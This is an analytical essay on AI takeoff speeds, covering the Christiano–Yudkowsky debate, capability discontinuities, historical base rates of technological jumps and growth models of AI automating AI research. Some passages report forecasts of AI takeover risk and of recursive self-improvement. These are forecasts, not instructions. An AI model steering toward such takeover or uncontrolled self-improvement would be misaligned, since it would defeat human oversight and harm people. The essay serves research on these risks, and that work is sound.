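They also disagreed about whether capable AI would show up in economic statistics. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth of about 5% a year until everyone died, because he thought regulation would stop AI from doubling world output, however capable it was. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help much when getting permission to sell it takes years. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and chip plants left plenty of room for growth, and he thought it improbable that every country would obstruct them all.

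This part of the dispute is more about AI's effect on world output than about jumps in capability. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, output could stay flat through years of smooth progress in AI. Christiano's 2018 test, which requires a four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling, would then fail even though capability had never jumped.

Christiano did think a hard takeoff was very likely in one scenario, where people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. In MTAIR's terms, that would be an explosion with an abrupt start.

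The two men struggled to find bets that would settle the argument. Christiano considered it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought this would be hard. Christiano expected revenue from Codex, the coding assistant OpenAI had just released, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him much. Christiano objected that someone who allows for so many outcomes can't later claim that events have proved him right.

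In 2021 Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually, while Yudkowsky thought AI doing *all* of the research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. This difference is now easier to judge, because in 2026 both Christiano and his sceptical critics describe AI as already doing part of the work, which fits the gradual account. That evidence doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who never ruled out useful precursors, and it leaves open whether a threshold lies ahead.

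### Christiano's position in November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public talks on AI safety in Toronto, and then a long interview. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said that he was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported. His dates are now very close:

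- In the interview, which Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.
- He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions.
- For the next three years, Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

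The 2022 summary of his debate with Yudkowsky also gave a figure of one-third, but as his probability of a fast takeoff, regardless of when AI arrived. The new figure is a forecast of a date, so someone could hold both without having changed their mind about jumps.

Christiano still expects the feedback loop to drive the rise. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on his main short-term worry, that AI development is increasingly automated and that this automation then rapidly increases the quality and quantity of labour going into AI research. This is an explosion without a jump, the same combination he defended in 2018.

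He was alarmed partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports his view that the advances of October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. In the lecture he asked what would happen if progress in machine learning sped up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more investment.

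A surge of results in mathematics can end as a one-off gain, because new theorems mostly don't make the next AI system better. In machine learning, better training methods do improve the next system, which can then find more of them. The mathematics precedent therefore shows that AI can suddenly become productive in a research field, but not that this feedback loop would be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

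His new dates also make his 2018 forecast less likely to come true. Doubling world output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while growth of about 3% a year raises output by only 13% over the same period. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and the economy doubled within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would have been fast by Christiano's test. The forecast could still come true if the physical economy took several years to catch up with the software. In either case, the feedback loop could have caused the whole rise without any jump in capability.

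### Scepticism about the loop in 2026

In September 2026, Naam offered one of the fullest recent cases against an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but argues that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He points to sharply diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources needed to maintain the current pace, and the absence of any runaway acceleration in the data. He also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

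Naam's position is hard to place in MTAIR's table. He rejects an intelligence explosion but expects "incredibly rapid" progress compared with nearly any other technology, so he is not a sceptic who expects little to change. His argument also addresses only the self-improvement loop. He says he remains open to breakthroughs that could change the outlook, which leaves the question of a discontinuity largely unanswered.

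AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, reviewed the arguments it had seen for a large discontinuity in AI progress. It found none of them convincing, given how rare such jumps are in technology generally, but it regarded the question as open. This conclusion is compatible with both Christiano's view and Hanson's.

Much of the recent debate is about whether and when an intelligence explosion will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed mainly about the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence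 in 2027. They agreed that even the lower probability warranted a serious plan.

### What AI researchers thought in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. They presented a version of the explosion argument, which says that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 10%.

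The two answers don't necessarily conflict. Progress could become ten times faster over five years without AI getting far beyond human level in the first two. The explosion-only trajectory in the numerical example above also stays close to the old trend for the first year after HLMI. The scenario in the first question also requires AI to do nearly all research, which may happen only some time after HLMI exists.

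Neither question isolates a discontinuity, since vastly superhuman AI within two years could come from one, from an intelligence explosion, or from both. The survey was also taken three years ago, when AI did much less of the research.

### What would a defence of a jump without an explosion look like?

Nobody in MTAIR's table expects a discontinuity without an intelligence explosion. The position is coherent, but a defender would have to explain both why capability jumps and why the jump doesn't continue.

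The leap could come from a new method, such as the AI paradigm that Steven Byrnes argues for in *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*. It could also come from idle hardware. Suppose HLMI needs 1,000 chips to run and its developer owns 100,000. The developer can start a hundred copies on the first day. Once those copies are using all the chips, further growth depends on more chips or better software.

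*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sets three conditions for an intelligence explosion in software: improvements do not become steeply harder to find, there is no ceiling just above human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. Someone defending a discontinuity without an explosion could argue that any one of these conditions fails. They would also have to rule out an explosion in hardware, in which AI designs better chips that then run more AI.

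Steeply diminishing returns can stop the loop even after a large jump. Suppose the last doubling of capability took human researchers a year, and each further doubling takes ten times as much work as the one before. The hundred copies start by doing a hundred times as much research as the humans did, and their output doubles with each doubling of capability. The next four doublings take about five weeks, six months, two and a half years and more than twelve years. Progress slows almost to a halt even though AI is improving AI throughout.

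A coherent defence of a jump without an intelligence explosion needs improvement to be fairly easy up to some point near or above human level and much harder after it. If intelligence were hard to improve at every level, that would count against the jump as well as the explosion. In MTAIR's model, greater difficulty around HLMI means that reaching it probably takes more separate breakthroughs, so each one is a smaller step. The model treats a rapid rise in difficulty *beyond* HLMI separately.

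Naam's argument could partly support the case for a jump without an explosion. He argues that the self-improvement loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, but he allows for breakthroughs. If he is right about the loop, and one of those breakthroughs raises capability without strengthening it, there would be a jump without an explosion.

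## What could make capabilities jump near human level without self-improvement?

AI could jump to HLMI from well below it, or the first HLMI could be far more capable than the definition requires. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* models the two cases separately because they have different causes. A jump to HLMI depends on the size of the last missing step, while a jump beyond it depends on how far the first system overshoots and how much spare hardware it can use.

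### Jumps up to HLMI

The last thing needed for HLMI could be computing power or software. If it is computing power, developers already have the right methods and are waiting for enough chips. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power has brought a similar improvement. If the next one does too, AI just short of HLMI will be almost as capable as HLMI, and there will be no jump. A jump requires capability to depart from this trend, so that a system with slightly too little computing power is much weaker than one with enough. Martin and Eth suspect that whether this happens depends on the kind of AI. Their model gives each kind a fixed probability of a departure from the trend, and they acknowledge that this part needs more detail.

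If software comes last, the size of the final step depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth assume that breakthroughs are all about the same size, so the last one covers half the remaining distance if two are missing and 2% if fifty are. To decide what counts as "few", they looked at the history of AI, which they tentatively divided into three paradigms (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, is one of the smaller ones.

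| Remaining before HLMI | New paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 |

Only the first row makes a large final step likely. It includes the case where no breakthroughs remain, in which any jump has to come from computing power. Martin and Eth also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four remaining breakthroughs: understanding language or common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own mental activity. They note that each might be a series of smaller breakthroughs, which could move Russell's estimate from "few" to "intermediate".

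The assumption of equal sizes is doubtful. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from this period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. In MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the same researchers attribute most of the improvement to innovations whose benefit grows with computing power. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, so one or two breakthroughs mattered far more than the rest.

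Even so, the transformer's benefit arrived gradually. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. The extra factor of ten would then appear over seven years as developers bought more chips, without any new idea. If researchers had first tried the transformer in 2025, the whole gain would have come at once.

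Whether late discoveries generally cause jumps depends on how insight and computing power combine. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about Christiano's case for gradual progress, argues that if the two are substitutes, more computing power makes any single insight less important and progress smoother. If they are complements, more computing power makes each insight more valuable, so a late discovery produces a bigger jump. The post tentatively guessed that insight and computing power had shifted from substitutes to complements in AI as researchers relied less on expert knowledge of particular tasks. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues fit this guess, since the innovations that mattered most were those that gained from scale.

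#### Missing gears

A small breakthrough can also produce a large final jump in capabilities if the rest of the system is of little use without it. Martin and Eth call this "missing gears". Their example is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software. An emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

One candidate for the missing component in current AI is long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that deficits in these areas may be holding AI back and that something may "click" once developers fix them. This is one of several guesses in the supplement.

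A missing gear matters less when something else can do its job. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so an AI can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, whereas an animal in the wild gets no such help. For example, if a person already keeps notes for an AI with poor memory, the gain from adding a proper memory is only the improvement over those notes. This argument doesn't work for whole brain emulation, because nobody can do the job of a missing part of a simulated cortex.

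### Jumps beyond HLMI

The first HLMI might overshoot its developer's goal of human-level ability and end up far above it. Martin and Eth think this depends on the type of HLMI and on whether intelligence is hard to improve around the human level. If it is easy, a single step can carry a system well past people. The range of human ability may also be narrow compared with the range AI passes through, in which case even steady progress would cross it quickly.

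A related argument is that uneven skills could cause a jump. An AI can replace a person at a job only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be much better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that this should cause jumps whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. Developers also usually introduce machines that do part of a job while a person does the rest.

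#### Why spare hardware enlarges a jump but doesn't cause one

A hardware overhang exists if far more computing power is available when HLMI arrives than HLMI needs, like the idle chips in the earlier example that let a developer start 100 copies on the first day. In MTAIR's model, an overhang is not sufficient for a jump, even though it seems to guarantee one.

If progress has been gradual, last year's system could do the same work less efficiently, say with 1,250 chips per copy instead of 1,000. The developer's 100,000 chips would already be running 80 copies of it. Replacing those with 100 copies of the new system would raise output by only 25%, an ordinary year's improvement, because earlier systems had already used up the overhang.

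If last year's system could not do the work at all, however many chips it had, the developer goes from no artificial workers to 100 in a day. Without the overhang, it would have gone from none to one. The spare hardware makes the jump a hundred times larger, but the jump happens only because the new system can suddenly do something its predecessor could not.

AI Impacts makes the same point about ordinary software. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of machines, but it replaces a slightly worse audio player that was already there. Another version of the argument is that searching for a good design takes more computing power than training one system, which takes more than running it, so whoever succeeds in the search will have plenty of hardware left to run copies. AI Impacts replies that those copies would also normally replace AI that was only a little worse.

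Printing may be a historical example of an overhang. A table in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* attributes the big jump that came with Gutenberg to a technology developed for a harder problem, printing Chinese characters, and then applied to the much smaller Latin alphabet. This explanation works only if Gutenberg drew on Chinese printing, which is uncertain. If he did, the spare capability had existed for centuries before his press produced the jump in Europe.

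### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a jump compares humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, which is a short time for evolution, and their brains have the same main parts. According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the chief anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Yet only humans have gone to the moon. Because brains grew gradually, the supplement calls this a threshold effect, in which slightly more of the same ingredient produces a very different result. The same could happen to AI, and nobody knows where the threshold is.

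Size alone is unlikely to cause such a jump in AI. The supplement's notes list the language model GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPT-3 at 175 billion, and cite an unofficial estimate of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in four years, equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans more than five times. The models became much more useful, but none of these increases produced a difference like the one between chimpanzees and humans. There could still be a threshold at larger sizes, or one that depends on something other than size.

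Christiano's reply is that evolution was not trying to produce what people are good at. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument at length:

1. Chimpanzees gain little from designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution did not select them for these skills.
2. Simple changes that would have made them much better at such skills could therefore have gone unused for a long time.
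3. When circumstances changed and the skills began to pay, evolution could pick up these changes quickly. Progress was fast because selection had started late.
4. AI developers select for usefulness all the time. They will take the easy gains as they appear, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

Christiano adds that evolution acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on, though the group gains a great deal. AI Impacts infers that if someone had bred animals for human-like success, there would probably have been a stage with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker human-like abilities. It also doubts that the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies mainly in individual intelligence, since language lets people build on what others have learned.

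Yudkowsky replied in his published 2021 discussion with Christiano. He agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he argued that a small change in design can bring a large gain in generality, whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution changed relatively few genes between the common ancestor and modern humans, yet humans became competent in a huge number of fields at once. Brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations. He thought Christiano had explained why the human case might be different, but had not shown that a smooth path exists.

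Christiano's reply holds only if two claims are true. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* offers rough guesses at the probability of each. It gives a 50% chance that there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will keep finding and using every simple but powerful change to their systems.

Culture may have its own threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − p) steps before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 steps at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Steady improvement in copying therefore makes culture valuable rather abruptly, even if evolution had been selecting for culture from the start. AI has largely passed this threshold, because software can be copied exactly and language models begin with an enormous written record.

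The low answer to the second question rests partly on history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early neural networks, the field dismissed neural networks, which now dominate it. Developers also understand little of what happens inside their models, so they can more easily miss an important idea. They may be unable to specify exactly which abilities they want, so they train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills generalise. Such training can overlook an ability for the same reason evolution did.

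Neither side has a decisive argument. Christiano's reply shows that the human case is weak evidence that a capability will jump when people are deliberately improving it. Yudkowsky's answer shows that a small design change can have a very large effect. Developers will avoid such a jump only if they find weaker forms of the change first.

### A simple core of intelligence

If general intelligence depends on one simple idea, the discovery of that idea could cause a jump. The fullest recent case for this comes from Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, who expects superintelligence to come from a new algorithm that works more like the brain. His argument has five steps:

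1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a nearly uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome, so the algorithm must be fairly simple.
2. Without modification, this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody has to redesign a brain for each new job.
3. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, and none of them yields a program with anything like its abilities. At least one very powerful learning algorithm is therefore still undiscovered.
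4. Language models lack it. They get most of their power from imitating human text, and developers make up for the difference with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.
5. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take little more work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

The fifth step produces the jump. Byrnes thinks imitation gives language models useful abilities early, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn them from scratch. Most of the difficulty would come before anyone noticed the system. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more. He expects a brain-like system to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two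 years, possibly within a single training run. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system.

This would be a discontinuity in MTAIR's sense, because self-improvement plays no essential part in it. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance falls while optimization power can stay the same. Byrnes accepts that AI might shorten the last stage of its development by doing research on itself, but he argues that it would already have the general competence that matters by then. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky has overemphasized self-improvement.

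#### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes argues that a simple core of intelligence could take a long time to discover, even though it would be valuable. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but his counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a proof can be hard to find without being intricate, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

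AI Impacts finds the general argument from simplicity weak. Many inventions are simple, yet large jumps are rare, so simplicity alone can't make a jump likely. The argument would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's strongest answer is the cortex, which proves that a good algorithm exists but not that the algorithm will work badly until it is almost complete.

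#### Would a weaker version come first?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pressed this point in the comments on *Foom and doom 1*. He expects a weaker version of the new algorithm to appear first, perhaps combined with language models, so that it joins the existing trend. Someone would probably use a much larger cluster of chips to run an inefficient version that could automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Nor does a simple core imply quick development. Greenblatt thinks the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet reaching the present level took years of research.

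He also disputed the comparison with board games. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. For AlphaZero, he estimated a gain of two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computing power. He estimated that going from a skilled player to strongly superhuman play is a gain of 5.5 standard deviations and takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI that is matching the best people, he expected a slower rate of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the full 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power.

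Byrnes replied that language models correspond to the earlier Go programs and the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison counts against the new algorithm arriving suddenly in an unprepared world, because it implies that language models will already have automated a substantial share of human work.

Another commenter argued that evolution improves designs only through small useful steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that are each useful alone, but allowed that one of them might account for most of the value. A further reply compared the brain with a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So even if the brain evolved gradually, people copying it may not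 make gradual progress.

Byrnes's conclusion from the history of language models gives the fifth step some support, though he calls this kind of analogy weak evidence. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer itself, have raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. If so, engineers get close to the best version of a method fairly soon after discovering the method, and a new one might also mature quickly.

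The fourth step now looks weaker than it did in 2025. Byrnes expected language models to remain everyday research tools rather than become autonomous researchers. The hundreds of mathematical results that alarmed Christiano in autumn 2026 are evidence against this, though they don't meet Byrnes's own test, which requires an AI to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If language models get close to HLMI, a brain-like algorithm could still cause a jump, but the jump would start from a higher level and be more likely to take AI beyond HLMI than up to it.

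### How often have other technologies jumped?

AI Impacts looked for past jumps to see how often they happen. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Subtracting the five years that passed, the jump counts as 95 years.

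They called a jump *moderate* if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and *large* if it was worth at least 100. They also called a jump *robust* if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a definite departure from it.

| | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps of more than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Large jumps | 39 | 15 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 16 |
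| Large and robust jumps | 14 | 12 |

Ten events account for all 14 large, robust jumps, because some caused jumps in more than one trend. Grace (2020) counted another five events with robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these frequencies are closer to an upper limit than an average.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable increased message speed by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate would have. For nuclear weapons, the equivalent jump in energy released per weight of explosive was about 7,000 years. In 1987 a new superconducting material brought 140 years of progress in the maximum temperature for superconductivity. Progress on that measure then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year, so a jump can be followed by a change in the rate of progress.

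Large jumps were most common in trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of ships. Of these 16 trends, 11 had a large jump, compared with three of the eight that tracked a basic physical quantity. There were no large jumps in the six trends that came close to measuring how well a product served its purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could process in a day. Six is a small number, but if these trends were as prone to large jumps as the whole sample, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none.

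Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference. They brought a huge jump in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective, though the evidence was weak. This pattern supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying to improve. HLMI is a threshold of usefulness, so the third group is the closest comparison.

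The study found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in either of its two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition. The error rate fell sharply in 2012 with the neural network AlexNet, but the image recognition result is weak evidence because only two earlier years of competition data were available for comparison.

The study leaves out one kind of jump, the first appearance of something new. The number of roller coasters once went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. HLMI could similarly "start high" on some measure that had always been zero. AI Impacts replies that if the measure were important, a broader one would already exist and would also jump. For instance, an AI with a new ability that transformed the economy would suddenly be much better at turning resources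 into profit.

### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects cases where small models failed at a task almost completely and larger ones succeeded. For example, accuracy in arithmetic stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. The paper calls such abilities emergent because they could not be predicted from the results of small models. If HLMI depends on abilities of this kind, extra computing power could produce the departure from trend that MTAIR's hardware route requires.

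Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring created much of the effect. Many of the tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. If an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right independently with probability q, the chance of a perfect answer is q^10.

| Accuracy per symbol | Chance of a perfect answer |
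|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per symbol rises steadily down the table, while the test score stays close to zero and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit, progress looked much smoother.

That reply weakens the claim that models change abruptly inside, but it doesn't make the harsh score wrong. Someone who asks an AI to transfer money needs every digit to be right. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. An AI that makes an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of its steps gets through about 100 steps on average, and cutting that rate to 0.1% raises the average to about 1,000. Usefulness can therefore rise suddenly while the underlying accuracy improves at its usual pace. A forecaster who tracks that accuracy can anticipate such a rise, but not a breakthrough that nobody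 has made yet.

In 2025, MIT FutureTech showed that some algorithmic innovations give a larger advantage as computing power grows, so small experiments can underestimate how well a method will work at full scale. This finding concerns training efficiency and doesn't settle how particular abilities appear. Broad measures of progress look smoother than single tests. For example, the length of task that AI can complete, which METR tracks, has grown roughly exponentially, though there may have been a jump when reasoning models arrived.

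### From the base rate to HLMI

The estimated chance of a jump depends heavily on whether jumps are counted per year or per new record. AI Impacts found an average of about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance per decade for any one trend. It also found that about 1.4% of new records were large, robust jumps. If each record-breaking AI system had an independent 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one in twenty systems would be 25%. Counting per record probably overstates the risk for AI, because AI developers set records far more often than cathedral builders did.

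The size threshold matters even more. If AI capability doubles every year, ten years of progress is a thousandfold gain and a hundred years is a gain of about 10^30. A jump worth four years of progress, like the 16-fold one in the example above, would not count even as moderate in AI Impacts' study, but it could take AI from well below HLMI to well above it. The study therefore shows that enormous jumps are rare, but it doesn't directly estimate how often the smaller jumps that would matter in such a fast-moving field occur, though they are presumably more common.

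Other considerations support an estimate above the base rate. AI depends directly on computing power, which is becoming exponentially cheaper, and most of the technologies in the study did not depend directly on a resource like that. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that fields built on DNA sequencing would be a better comparison. If insight and computing power are complements, an idea that researchers overlook for another five years will have a larger effect when they find it, because they will have more computing power to use with it. The human–chimpanzee comparison also deserves some weight, since human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence arising.

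The strongest reason to stay near the base rate is that developers are working directly on usefulness, and measures of that kind showed no large jumps. Developers also have far more money and staff than the lone inventors behind some historical surprises, which leaves fewer easy gains to find. AI already does part of AI research, too. As existing systems get closer to HLMI, less room remains for a jump up to it, and the case for a discontinuity depends more on a jump beyond it. That would require AI to overshoot HLMI, or researchers to find something like Byrnes's algorithm while many chips were running much weaker systems.

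## When does a feedback loop in AI research become an explosion?

Whether a feedback loop in AI research becomes an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps research, how much harder the next one is to find, and how long each cycle takes.

### The growth exponent

The simplest model of the loop is the one behind the four trajectories,

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is AI capability, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, the speed of progress rises by a factor of 2^p. The percentage growth rate is the speed divided by A, or kA^(p−1), so it rises with A only if p is above 1. Starting from capability A₀, the solutions are:

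| Exponent | Capability at time t | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| p < 1 | [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)) | Slower than exponential (a straight line at p = 0, quadratic at p = 0.5) |
| p = 1 | A₀·e^(kt) | Exponential |
| p > 1 | [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)) | Hyperbolic, with a vertical asymptote |

In the last row, A becomes infinite when the expression in square brackets reaches zero. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before (half as long at p = 2, 71% as long at p = 1.5), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

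Even when the exponent p is above 1, the asymptote can be far away. If capability is doubling once a year at the start, the asymptote is 1.44/(p−1) years away, which is 1.4 years at p = 2, about 14 years at p = 1.1 and 144 years at p = 1.01. At p = 1.01, the growth rate doubles only after capability has risen by a factor of about 10^30, so the loop would be almost impossible to distinguish from exponential growth.

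### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe ordinary research:

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

Economists call this the semi-endogenous growth model. A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

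The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as A rises. At β = 0.5, it halves every time A quadruples. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

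AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose AI can do research as well as people, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run. With computing power C, the research workforce is L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the form kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 when λ > β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

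The condition λ > β can also be written as r = λ/β > 1, where r is the returns to research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Input is cumulative because technology builds on all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year count as twice the input of 100. If r is 1.2, one doubling of cumulative research input brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research, the workforce also goes through 1.2 doublings, and the loop accelerates.

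Their historical example is human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the Common Era. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers, but also more ideas about how to farm. Population growth has since slowed, which illustrates their point that accelerating growth is always only part of an S-shaped curve.

Whether the loop accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on β, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.2 but lowers p to 1.05, which doubles the time to the asymptote from 14 years to 29 if capability is doubling yearly at the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example in which λ − β, which equals p − 1, is 0.39. Efficiency then has to double about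 8.5 times, a gain of nearly 370-fold, before its growth rate is ten times higher.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, here called p, while Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, but their other values don't match. For example, a ratio of 1.2 can't produce an exponent above about 1.17, since λ is at most 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that some authors write the condition as a sum and others as a fraction, λ/(1−φ) > 1, where φ is 1 − β.

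### What can weaken the loop

The derivation assumes that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as one link in a feedback loop and give each link an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. The strengths of separate loops add up, and acceleration requires a total above 1.

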